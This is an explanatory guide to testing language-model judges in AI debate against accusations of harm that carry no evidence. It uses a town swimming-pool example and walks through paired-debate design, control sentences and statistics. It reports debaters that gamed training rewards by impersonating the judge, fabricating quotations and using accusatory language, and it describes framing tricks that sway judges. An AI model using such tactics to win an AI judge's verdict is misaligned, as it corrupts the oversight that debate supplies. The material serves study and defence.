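# Testing and hardening language-model judges against accusations of harm in debate

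## What is a harm-framing attack on a language-model judge?

A harm-framing attack is an attempt to win a debate before a language-model judge by presenting the other side as harmful, without adding any evidence of harm. The judge is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that reads a debate or a set of answers and decides which side wins or what score to give. The verdict is its decision or the probability it states that one side wins. AI developers use these judges because human assessors are slow and expensive, and because people struggle to check some of the work that models now produce.

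Developers train many of the models used as judges to avoid harm, and this training may lead a judge to give the word "dangerous" more weight than it deserves. Few studies test this directly. Most of the evidence comes from related manipulations, such as emotional wording, bluffing and padding, and it is unclear how well it applies to harm framing.

### How a debate reaches its verdict

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a human or a weaker model picks the winner. The method depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

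In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two debaters defended different answers to a question about a short story that they could read and the judge could not. In each round, both wrote at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. Speeches were limited to 150 words, and a tool marked each quotation as verified or unverified. After three rounds, the judge read the transcript and chose an answer. Language-model judges chose correctly 76% of the time, against 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues scored each debater by its win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picked its answer, and had the debaters swap answers because some answers are easier to defend.

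Debate's benefit to AI judges is less certain when there is no hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about little-known technologies. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = .068).

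To illustrate harm framing, suppose a town council is considering closing its swimming pool. Debater A argues for closure and debater B argues against it. The council might ask the judge a question of fact, such as whether an earlier closure saved money, with A arguing that it did and B that it did not. Or it might ask a question of choice, such as whether the pool should close.

### What happens when the verdict is a reward

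A wrong verdict matters more in training than in an experiment, where it spoils one data point, because in training the verdict becomes the debater's reward and the debater drifts towards whatever earns more of it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model this way on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the reward). The model wrote solutions as "Alice" and criticised them as "Bob". A smaller, fixed model voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

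If the pool debate is scored the same way and the sentence "this is a dangerous position" moves two of the eight votes from debater A to debater B, then B gains 0.25 and A loses 0.25. Training then makes that sentence a little more likely in the next debate, regardless of which debater is right about the pool.

Kenton and colleagues saw other tricks spread in roughly this way. Without a critic, Alice began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. When the judge was weakened, Bob fabricated quotations, and Alice, if given a rebuttal, used capital letters and accusatory language against Bob. Alice's accusations resemble the harm-framing attack but are not a case of it, because the dispute was about mathematics. Debate also performed better overall. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held up, while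 accuracy without a critic peaked at 72.6% and then declined. But Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge's errors unless something restrains them (the study used word limits), and they warn that value judgements may behave differently from mathematics.

One of the two possible errors can be worse than the other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a format where one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees. In that format, endorsing a wrong answer reinforces the proposer's flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. With two opposed debaters, neither error merely withholds a reward, because one debater is always rewarded.

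### Four grades of harm charge

Debater B can bring harm into the pool debate in at least four ways. The town and the figures in the last row are invented.

| Grade | Debater B's sentence | Did the earlier closure save money? | Should the pool close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "This is a dangerous position." | No reason either way | No reason either way |
| Attack on character | "Only someone who cares nothing for children would argue this." | No reason either way | No reason either way |
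| Unsupported prediction | "If the pool closes, children will drown." | No reason either way | No reason either way |
| Supported harm argument | "During the last closure school swimming lessons stopped, and the share of eleven-year-olds able to swim a length fell from 70% to 45%." | Irrelevant | A reason to keep it open, perhaps a decisive one |

The top three rows are harm framing. To see why they should not move the judge, ask how much likelier B's sentence is if the pool ought to stay open than if it ought to close:

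*P*(sentence | the pool should stay open) / *P*(sentence | the pool should close)

By Bayes' rule, the judge's odds after hearing the sentence are its earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. B did not choose its side and its job is to win, so it would call closure dangerous in either case. The ratio is therefore about 1, and the odds barely change. The slur on A's character shouldn't change them either. It might matter if A were a witness asking for trust, but the judge can read all of A's arguments, and A also did not choose its side.

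The drowning prediction is a harder case because it names a way closure could hurt someone. A judge may fill in the rest from its own knowledge of swimming and drowning. Any reason to vote for B then comes from that knowledge, since B has said nothing about how likely or how large the harm would be in this town.

The sentence about the swimming lessons is different because B would have trouble producing it if the figures had not fallen. This is true only if somebody can check the figures. A debater that is free to invent statistics can make an unsupported prediction look supported, so Bob's fabricated quotations are worrying here and a device like the verified quotation is useful.

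Even a true and well-documented harm can be irrelevant to the question. If the council asks whether the earlier closure saved money, the fall in swimming ability doesn't affect the answer unless, for example, the council then had to pay for buses to a pool in the next town. A judge that decides the money question in B's favor because children stopped learning to swim has made a mistake. So a good judge has to check whether each claim of harm bears on the question, rather than ignore all such claims or accept every one that comes with evidence.

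### Why a judge might side with the accuser

The usual training of a language model does not teach it to weigh an accusation in a debate. The model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further on ratings of its answers, and some of those ratings reward helpfulness. A safety-trained model has also learned to refuse or avoid harmful content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent or encouragement for a user who plans to hurt someone. A helpful-only model has been trained to follow requests but not to refuse harmful ones.

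The attack is suspected to work because the effects of this training carry over into judging, though this is still a hypothesis. Raters mark a model down for endorsing something harmful, and once B has called closure dangerous, a verdict for A begins to look like such an endorsement. A verdict for B is safer, since raters seldom punish a model for declining to back something that has been called harmful. If this is right, the judge should lean toward the accuser even on the question about the accounts, where harm is irrelevant.

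The attack could also backfire. Safety training usually discourages abuse as well, so a judge might count B's slur on A's character against B.

The evidence on this hypothesis is so far indirect. *BiasScope* (2026), which covers automatic detection of biases in language-model judges, defines "moral bias" as judging by one's own moral standards, which can lead to dismissing accurate information that conflicts with them. This definition describes the suspected fault, but the paper does not measure it for accusations of harm. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that social framing alone can shift models' moral judgements, sometimes in harmful directions. This fits the safe-verdict explanation rather poorly, because a model that can be moved towards harm as well as away from it seems easy to sway in general, not especially cautious. Direct tests are needed to show whether judges change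 their verdicts when one side speaks of harm.

General pliability could take several forms, and each is a rival explanation for any success that B's accusation has.

Loaded words such as "dangerous" may sway a judge whether or not they concern harm. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) had language models add emotional framing to arguments while mostly preserving the reasoning, and found that the framing made human readers worse at spotting fallacies. Loaded words lengthened the arguments by only 4.5 words on average, so a debater can add emotion with little extra length.

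**Confident tone.** B also states its accusation flatly, and a judge may mistake confidence for a strong argument. The closest evidence again comes from people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 participants judge debates about detective stories, with one side using jargon, fallacies, padding or anchoring (introducing an idea early so that it influences how people judge what follows). Pooled, the tricks moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Jargon, the trick closest to a confident tone, moved them 7.2 points, but no single trick's effect was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the manipulation had swayed at least one of six language models, so the 8.6-point estimate is for tricks selected because they seemed to work.

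An accusation of harm makes an argument longer, and length alone can sway a judge. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken-dialogue systems, language-model judges favoured longer responses by 17.3%, and human judges by 12.9%. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic with no word limit soon won on almost every problem. However, *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found that models with plain instructions ranked short arguments more accurately than long ones, so padding may sometimes make the judge less accurate without helping the side that adds it.

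Elasky and colleagues suggest that some judges may also accept a critic's claims without checking them. In two of their five pairings of debater and judge, the judge checked the answer far less often after a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. A label without supporting reasons gives a judge nothing to check.

Replacing the accusation with other sentences can help distinguish these explanations. If length matters, B should do as well with a dull sentence about the pool's opening hours. If confidence matters, "this is plainly the weaker position" should work as well, and if emotion matters, "this is a heartbreaking position" should too. If the safe-verdict hypothesis is right, "dangerous" should work better than all of these, and a safety-trained judge should react to it more than a helpful-only one. More than one explanation may be true.

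### Moral questions have no answer key

If B's accusation swings the verdict on whether the earlier closure saved money, someone can catch the error by checking the council's accounts. The accounts can't settle whether the pool should close, because two careful people who agree on every figure may still disagree if one cares more about swimming lessons and the other about the rates. If the judge sides with B, it could have been swayed by the word "dangerous" or have made a defensible assessment of what the town would lose, and we can't tell which from the verdict alone.

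Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, encountered this when they applied debate to moral and subjective questions. They asked four models 300 questions, repeating and paraphrasing each one, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The four models then debated each other, sometimes defending their own answers and sometimes arguing against them, with a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. The instructions called for "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and made winning the primary objective, so debaters were free to call their opponents dangerous, although the experiment was not designed to test harm accusations.

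Models won more often when they argued for their own earlier answer. But when another model compared single arguments side by side, it preferred the ones written against the author's own answer, which also attacked more. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same stance about 85% of the time, whoever was debating, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior opinions explain much of this consistency. This makes the first result harder to interpret, because if the five models share many opinions, a debater arguing for its own answer will often be arguing for the judge's too.

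The judge's accuracy is unknown because there was no right answer to compare its verdicts with. The 85% consistency figure doesn't establish accuracy either, since a judge that always sided with whichever answer sounded less harmful would also be very consistent. The verdicts are harder still to interpret because the prompt asked both which debater was more convincing and which stance was right, and a judge might reasonably answer those questions differently.

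Some advocates of debate avoid such questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the argument a developer would need to base a safety claim on debate training. It limits that argument to questions about AI research and excludes any that involve value judgements. This is prudent, but it leaves out the questions where accusations of harm arise most naturally. It also does not prevent harm framing, since a debater can call an opponent dangerous even in a dispute about the accounts.

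On questions of value, where an answer often can't be proved wrong, we can test whether the wording changes the judge's decision. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) holds a moral conflict fixed while varying how the story is told and how the model is asked to judge it. The same reasoning applies to the pool, although the paper's variations are not accusations by a debater. We can test whether the judge, which kept the pool open, would have closed it if B had left out the word "dangerous".

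## How do you build two versions of a debate that differ only in the accusation?

Comparing debates that happen to contain accusations with debates that don't would tell us little about how accusations affect the judge. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) used a classifier to score how much language models' arguments about sacrificing one person for the greater good focused on harm. Models rated the act less morally acceptable when their arguments focused more on harm, although the correlations were weak (−0.16 to −0.19). Talk of harm may have lowered the ratings, but a model that already disapproved of the act would also have had more to write about harm, which would produce the same correlation. An experimenter can avoid this problem by adding the accusation to a finished debate, because the judge's opinion of the topic can't have produced the accusation.

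### Freezing the plain debate

To build a pair from the pool debate, you have A and B argue once in plain language and save the transcript. You remove any accusation of harm that slipped in, then make a copy and add "This is a dangerous position" to the end of one of B's speeches. Everything else stays the same, including A's speeches. The judge reads the two versions in separate conversations so that it can't compare them. Afterwards, you make another copy of the saved transcript in which A says the sentence instead of B.

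Rerunning the debate with B instructed to accuse would be easier, but B would probably choose different arguments and A would answer them differently. These differences could change the verdict.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, used both insertion and rewriting to test seven judges that scored single answers from 1 to 10. For four of the seven biases they studied, they attached a label or note and left the answer unchanged. One label attributed the answer to "an extremist", which is close to an attack on character, although it didn't come from an opponent. For the other three biases, a language model edited the answer. Human raters checked the versions rewritten for length and tone and confirmed that the edits had preserved quality.

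Insertion is cleaner, but a debater that had learned to accuse would probably do it throughout its speeches. Testing that means rewriting B's speeches, and a model asked to add accusations tends to change other things as well. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring what reward models (models that score answers during training) respond to, deals with this by rewriting twice. In the pool debate, one rewrite would add accusations to B's speeches and a second would remove them. The twice-rewritten version has much the same accidental changes of grammar and tone as the accusing one, so it is a fairer baseline than the original transcript. If the judge treats the original and the twice-rewritten version differently, the rewriting itself is affecting the verdict.

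### Why both sides must make the accusation

Suppose the judge picks B in 30% of plain debates. Suppose also that an accusation from either side makes the judge choose at random in half of the debates. When B makes the accusation, B's win rate rises to 40% (half of 30 plus half of 50). An experimenter who gave the accusation only to B, the weaker side, would report a 10-point gain for accusers. When A makes the accusation, A's win rate falls from 70% to 60%. The two changes average to zero, which is correct because the accusation makes the judge's choices more random without making it favour accusers.

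Dutta and Moharir's *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose between two chatbot answers to each of 100 prompts, and then challenged the choice. Some challenges only expressed doubt, some cited experts who disagreed, and some gave reasons. None was an accusation of harm. The judges changed 1% of their verdicts when asked the same question again, and none after a neutral request to reconsider. When the challenge argued for the answer they had rejected, they reversed 49% of their verdicts, and 74% if the challenge cited experts.

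Those reversals don't by themselves show that a challenger can steer the judge towards a chosen answer. The challenger always wanted a reversal, so a judge that wavered under any pressure would also have seemed steerable. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran another test in which they assigned the favoured answer without regard to the judge's first verdict, so about half of the challenges backed that verdict. The judges still reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they chose the favoured answer slightly less often than after a neutral request (49.4% against 51.3%). About as many reversals must have gone against the challenger as for it, so the challenges in this test unsettled the judges without pushing them towards the favoured answer.

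Training will reward accusations if they reliably win votes for the accuser, but not if they change the judge's votes without favoring either side on average.

Dutta and Moharir's two results are hard to reconcile, though. If a challenge to the first verdict overturns it 49% of the time, and about half of all challenges in the second test were against the first verdict, then about 24% of verdicts should have moved to the favoured answer. That is more than the total reversals in the second test, so the two tests probably differed in some other way too.

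A challenge after the decision also differs from an accusation inside the debate, because the judge has already committed to an answer and the challenger addresses it directly. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tests whether models give way more readily to a counterargument in a follow-up message than to the same counterargument in a side-by-side comparison. Harm framing in a debate belongs with the side-by-side case, so Dutta and Moharir's percentages may not carry over, though their way of assigning targets is worth copying.

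### Why the speaking order must change

If B always speaks last, we can't separate the effect of B's accusation from the effect of speaking last. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison in both orders and, if the preference flips, declaring a tie or asking a human. A paired test should also use both orders, but it should keep both verdicts and average them rather than declare a tie. A judge whose verdict flips with the order is probably close to undecided, and an accusation is most likely to change the verdict in those debates.

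Swapping the order of the speeches is easy when both debaters write at the same time, as they did in Khan and colleagues' debates about short stories. If B's speech answers A's, a swap leaves B rebutting something the judge hasn't read yet. In that case the experimenter needs a separate plain debate for each order and builds pairs from each one.

### What the control sentences exclude

A clear shift towards the accuser might still come from something other than the accusation, such as length or a blunt tone, so the experimenter also tries other sentences in the same place in B's speech.

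| Sentence added to B's speech | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "This is a dangerous position." | The harm framing under test |
| "This is a careless position." | If B gains as much, hostility or bluntness explains the shift and harm does not |
| "This pool has six lanes." | If B gains as much, extra length or the edit itself explains the shift |
| The fall in swimming ability after the last closure, with figures | If B gains nothing on whether the pool should close, the judge is ignoring real harm as well |

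The careless version differs from the dangerous one by a single word. If the attack is on A's character, the two versions are "my opponent is dangerous" and "my opponent is careless". However, "careless" may be a milder word. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), three language models rated the persuasive rhetoric in written explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing the correct answer, and they agreed closely on which techniques used more of it (an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). Similar ratings of how harsh each word sounds might show that "idiotic" is a closer match for "dangerous" than "careless" is. But the ratings in that study did not predict how badly each technique affected the judges, so two sentences with equal ratings may still affect a judge differently.

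"Careless" also has the drawback of hinting that A has the facts wrong, which is more relevant to whether the earlier closure saved money than an accusation of danger is. Using several accusations that don't concern harm is safer than relying on one.

The sentence about the lanes is there because judges can react to meaningless changes. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tests this with four judges by altering only the spelling and punctuation of a response, and its title states the conclusion. But a pointless remark about lanes may make B seem to ramble and lose votes, and the harm framing will then look effective only because it was compared with a bad sentence. *Judging the Judges* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own padded answers, since judges may be reacting to the quality of the padding rather than the length, and partly addresses it by also shortening answers. In the pool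 debate, the experimenter could avoid filler by cutting a dull five-word sentence from B's speech when adding the accusation, which keeps the length equal.

Unlike the other controls, the supported harm argument tests whether the judge still takes real harm into account. A judge could ignore every accusation by ignoring harm altogether, and it would seem fair until the council asked it about a pool whose closure really did hurt children. The sentence about swimming lessons is 23 words, much longer than the others, so it needs its own filler of the same length for comparison.

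Pairing each of the four added sentences with each of the two sides gives eight versions of a debate, and the plain version makes nine. Running all nine in both speaking orders gives 18 versions for each question. A language model can judge all 18 cheaply, but human judges can't.

### When the accusation brings in a new fact

The hardest part is making sure that the accusation adds no information. A judge that reads "This is a dangerous position" might infer that the town has a river where children would swim instead, or that the next pool is a long way off, even though the sentence seems to state no facts about the pool. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) describes the same problem in surveys of people, where, for example, calling a country "a democracy" also changes what readers believe about where it is. If "dangerous" works this way and the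 verdict shifts, the judge may have given weight to the word itself, or it may have revised its beliefs about the town and then decided sensibly based on them.

Heavier rewriting makes this worse. One example in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* replaces people who "don't like" K-pop with people who "hate" it, which is a different group. Human annotators checked a sample of 200 of the study's rewritten arguments and judged that 89% kept the original reasoning. This is a good result for automatic rewriting, but the remaining 11% could matter a lot. If the accusation gives B a real new reason in 11% of pairs, and that reason changes the verdict to B in half of them, B gains 5.5 percentage points without any bias in the judge.

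Human readers can catch added facts if they see both versions, with the added words marked, and are asked whether those words state or imply anything about the pool, the town or the debaters that the plain version lacks. If the words do, the pair needs to be repaired or dropped. Readers who see only one version are much less useful. When Liu and colleagues asked participants in their detective study whether they had noticed biased debating, 48.6% of those who had read a plain debate said they had, compared with 55.2% of those who had read a manipulated one.

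Inferred facts need a different check, because readers may not notice that they are inferring them. One group can read the plain version and another the accusing version, and both can then estimate how far away the next pool is and how many children use this one. If the groups' answers differ, the word has changed what readers believe about the town. Adding these facts to both versions leaves less to guess. The same questions can also go to the judge.

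The readers should finish checking the pairs before anyone looks at the verdicts. Otherwise it would be too easy to find an extra fact in whichever pairs gave an inconvenient result.

No check will turn the drowning prediction into a bare label, so results for predictions should stay separate from results for "dangerous".

### A worked design with detective stories

Liu and colleagues' study of human judges is the fullest example of this kind of construction, although none of its four manipulations was harm framing. They took four short mysteries with known culprits and had one model accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. Each debate had six speeches, two each to set out the facts, argue and rebut. Each story had one plain debate and sixteen altered ones, which applied each manipulation (anchoring, fallacies, jargon and padding) to one side at a time, in two variants.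 This made 68 debates in total. Because both the right and the wrong side used the manipulations, Liu and colleagues could measure whether a manipulation swayed judges separately from whether the judges were wrong.

For each altered debate, they regenerated only the manipulated side's argument and rebuttal. A content plan fixed the facts and conclusions in each speech, and a separate style plan governed the wording. The rebuttals answered a fixed summary of the opponent's claim rather than the opponent's words, so an unchanged rebuttal still made sense after the opponent's speech had changed. Using a fixed summary would also suit pairs of debates that differ only in an accusation of harm.

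The manipulations did not fully separate content from style. The padded version added an extra reason with its own supporting facts, so some of its estimated effect (11.1 percentage points, the largest) may be a sensible response to a stronger case. The manipulation closest to harm framing was moral equivalence, one of the seven fallacies, in which a debater likens a small fault to a grave one, for example by claiming that filing evidence late is no different from destroying it. Liu and colleagues do not estimate its effect separately.

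Each participant judged one debate. The estimates for the four manipulations ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, with a pooled estimate of 8.6, but only about 75 people saw each manipulation, too few to establish any single effect.

It was worth manipulating both sides because the measured effect depended heavily on which speaker used the manipulation. Participants chose the first speaker in 70.8% of plain debates, in 66.9% when the first speaker used a manipulation and in 49.7% when the second speaker did. Compared with plain debates, manipulation appeared to lower the first speaker's share by 3.9 points and raise the second speaker's by 21.1, an average gain of 8.6 points for the speaker who used it. A study that manipulated only the second speaker would have found an effect more than twice as large, and one that manipulated only the first would have found a small effect in the opposite direction.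 The difference between speakers may be partly luck, since only 72 people judged plain debates. The average doesn't depend on those debates, because it is half the gap between 66.9% and 49.7%.

The design handles speaking order less well. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this difference as an effect of order, but they never swapped the order within a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the stories were not equally hard. Among participants who explained their choice, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the others. Speaking order may have caused this difference, or the stories where the accuser spoke first may have been easier.

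### What happens when only successful manipulations survive

Liu and colleagues screened each altered debate with six language models. To pass, a debate had to move at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They regenerated any debate that failed until it passed.

Suppose a manipulation has no effect. Three of the six models favour each side in the plain debate, as they did in two of the stories, and each model changes its verdict at random one time in ten. There is a 27% chance that at least one of the three models opposed to the manipulated side moves towards it, and a 73% chance that none of the three already favouring that side moves away. The manipulation therefore passes about one time in five, and with repeated attempts it will pass eventually. The six models' verdicts will then show movement only in the expected direction, so we can't use them to estimate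 how susceptible language models are.

The human results are not circular in this way, since the participants' verdicts played no part in the selection. The screening wouldn't distort the human estimate if people and models were swayed by entirely different things. But some debates that sway models probably also sway people, which would make 8.6 points too high for ordinary jargon or padding. The figure may be more accurate for a debater that tests its wording on models first, and a debater in training does something similar.

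Xu and colleagues also selected pairs in which the judge's score had changed, in their case to find traces of bias inside the model, and then tested their findings on other inputs. A harm-framing study could similarly choose its accusations using one set of debates and judges, then measure the verdict shift using another. A study of what an ordinary accusation does should keep every pair that passes the human check, including those that changed no judge's verdict.

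Liu and colleagues also filtered debates by having a language model grade each side out of 30 on six criteria, one of which was respectful, non-abusive conduct. Both sides needed at least 27. This filter would cause trouble for a study of harm accusations because it might throw out the strongest attacks.

### Should the accused side get a reply?

In a frozen pair, A never responds to the accusation, because A's speeches were written before it was added. This ensures that the two versions differ only in the accusation, but it may exaggerate the accusation's effect, since a judge could take A's silence for agreement. Placing the accusation in a final round that neither side can answer reduces this problem, because nobody would expect a response there.

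Letting A write a new reply is more realistic, but the verdict then depends on how well A handles the attack. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026) compares denying an attack on character with attacking the accuser in return. If A calls B dangerous as well, both sides have used harm framing and the pair no longer tests a single accusation. Under a 150-word limit, 30 words of self-defence also leave only 120 for the pool, so A could lose ground even if the judge ignored the accusation.

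Freezing A's speeches is the right choice for measuring how the wording affects the judge. Measuring what a debater would gain by accusing during training requires letting A answer freely, as it could in training. A compromise is to give A a fixed denial, such as "Calling closure dangerous doesn't show that it is". This lets A respond without its skill varying from pair to pair, and the "careless" version can include a matching denial of the same length.

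## How do you measure a verdict that the accusation caused?

After the judge has read both versions of a debate, the side that made the accusation has won both, lost both, won only with the accusation or won only without it. Suppose A makes the accusation in 200 debates and the verdicts come out as follows. (These numbers, like the pool, are invented.)

| | A wins the accusing version | A loses the accusing version | Total |
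|---|---|---|---|
| A wins the plain version | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| A loses the plain version | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If *g* is the number of debates A gained by accusing (30), *l* the number it lost (10) and *n* the number of debates (200), then:

verdict shift = (*g* − *l*) / *n* = 20/200 = +10 percentage points

flip rate = (*g* + *l*) / *n* = 40/200 = 20%

The verdict shift is the change in A's win rate, so it is closer to what a debater is rewarded for in training. But flips in opposite directions cancel out. If A had gained 20 debates and lost 20, the shift would be zero even though 40 debates ended differently. The flip rate would still be 20%, but it counts every changed verdict, including those unrelated to the accusation.

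A won exactly half of the plain debates, so added randomness, which pulls win rates toward half, can't explain the shift here. If A had won more or less than half, the experimenter should average the shifts from A's and B's accusations.

The 95% interval for the shift is

(*g* − *l*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²/*n*) / *n*

which comes to 10 ± 6, or about 4 to 16 points. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of flip directly:

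(*g* − *l*)² / (*g* + *l*) = 20²/40 = 10

If the accusation favoured neither side, this number would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 10 about 0.2% of the time. The test leaves out the 160 debates whose verdict stayed the same. It has several versions, and the choice between them matters when few verdicts change. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives a medical example with seven changes in one direction and one in the other. The traditional "exact" version gives p = 0.070, and the "mid-p" version, which the paper recommends, gives 0.039.

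Pairing the debates also reduces the number needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that a formula that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as McNemar's test.

### How often does the judge disagree with itself?

Language models can give different verdicts on identical text, so some of the 40 flips would have happened without any accusation. The repeat baseline measures this:

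repeat baseline = debates in which two readings of the same text give different verdicts / all debates

Suppose the judge reads the 200 plain debates again and changes 24 verdicts (12%), half towards A and half away. More than half of the 20% flip rate could then be noise. The verdict shift doesn't need the same correction, because noise is as likely to move a verdict towards A as away from A. Noise still widens the interval, though.

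Setting the judge's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) to zero doesn't stop its verdicts from changing between identical runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, sent identical comparisons to four judges ten times at temperature zero and found flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the answers compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% overall but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once. A baseline flip rate from lopsided debates would therefore be too low for close ones, so the experimenter should measure it on the same debates used to test the accusation. Ayyagari recommends at least five re-runs.

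Published flip rates also need careful reading because papers define them differently. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports an average flip rate of 13.6% over 50 readings per question, measured as the share of readings that differ from the majority verdict. On a question where that share is 14%, two readings chosen at random differ from each other 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers, which may account for some of the disagreement.

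The most thorough case for a repeat baseline comes from a study of reworded instructions that included no debates or accusations of harm. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges 880 items covering four tasks: deciding whether a statement is accurate, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages and choosing the better of two responses. Each judge saw each item under two differently worded instructions that asked for the same thing, and saw the identical prompts again as a baseline. The study took each judge's agreement across the two wordings and subtracted its agreement with itself on the identical prompts.

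The raw agreement rates would have been misleading because they include rating changes that happen even when the prompt stays the same. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same coherence rating under both wordings 66.8% of the time, and one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash did so 62.8% of the time, which makes DeepSeek look slightly more sensitive to wording. When the same prompt was repeated, however, Llama always gave the same rating, while DeepSeek did so only 63.0% of the time. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 33.2 percentage points for Llama and 0.2 for DeepSeek.

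Rewording lowered agreement by an average across judges of 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on accuracy, 4.5 on which response was better and 3.4 on relevance. These averages leave out any judge that agreed with itself less than 90% of the time on the task, which excludes DeepSeek's drop of 0.2 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a drop that small from a judge that noisy as uninformative, because rewording can do little to lower agreement that is already low.

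Suppose the judge picks A with probability *p* after reading the plain version of a debate and *q* after reading the accusing version. The verdict shift is the average of *q* − *p* across debates. The excess flip rate, which is the flip rate minus the repeat baseline (averaged over the two versions), is the average of (*q* − *p*)². If the accusation raises A's chances from 45% to 55% in every debate, the shift is 10 points but the excess flip rate is only 1 point. An experimenter who looked only at excess flips would nearly miss an effect that training could exploit. If the accusation instead helps A in half the debates and hurts it equally in the rest, the shift is zero and the effect appears only in the excess flips.

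The baseline also has to come from the set-up in which the judge will work. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness (software that lets a model carry out tasks, here in batches of fifty items), its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The estimated effect of rewording fell from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though the model's agreement across wordings also fell.

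Repeated readings can reduce the noise as well as measure it. In an example with 164 coding problems from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging the answers over repeats reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from 4% to between 1% and 2%. In the 200 debates, averaging ten readings of each version would narrow the interval from ±6 points to about ±4, if the accusing version is as noisy as the plain one. More than ten readings would barely help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between debates.

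### Has the remedy removed the effect?

Suppose the experimenter adds a neutrality instruction and reruns both versions of all 200 debates. A now gains 18 debates by accusing and loses 12. The shift is +3 points, the flip rate is 15%, and McNemar's statistic is 6²/30 = 1.2, which is not significant.

The result doesn't show that the instruction worked. The test didn't detect a remaining shift, but it can't rule one out, because the interval runs from about −2 to +8 points. A shift of 8 would be nearly as bad as the original 10.

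To show that the effect is gone, the experimenter should decide beforehand how small a shift would be harmless, then require the whole interval to fall within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that fixes the limits in advance and also tests the same instrument on a comparison with no true effect and on known effects. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose 2 points as the smallest meaningful change, but acknowledge that they did so after seeing the first judge's results. With a flip rate of 15%, the experimenter would need about 1,440 debates to get an interval of 2 points either side, and that interval would fit within a 2-point limit only if the measured shift were exactly zero.

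Remedies are often summarised by how much of the problem they remove:

share of the shift removed = 1 − (shift after the remedy / shift before it) = 1 − 3/10 = 70%

This figure is much less certain than it looks, because both shifts are uncertain. If their errors are unrelated, the 95% interval for the share runs from about −20% to 126%, so the instruction could have made the effect slightly worse or reversed it. The reduction itself is 7 points, with an interval from −1 to 15, so we can't be confident that the instruction did anything, even if the shift was significant before the instruction and not significant after it.

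The true interval may be narrower, since the same debates appear before and after and their errors are probably correlated. The experimenter can allow for this by resampling the 200 debates with replacement, keeping all four verdicts on each debate together. Recomputing the share for thousands of these samples gives an interval. If the original shift was small, it will be close to zero in some samples, and dividing by it will make the share swing wildly. In that case, it is better to report only the two shifts and the difference between them in points.

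### Why debates on one topic count for less

All these intervals assume 200 unrelated debates, but an experimenter might write ten debates on each of 20 topics. If the judge is unusually protective of children, "dangerous" may sway it in all ten debates about the pool but in few of the ten about parking charges. We therefore learn less from ten pool debates than we would from ten debates on different topics.

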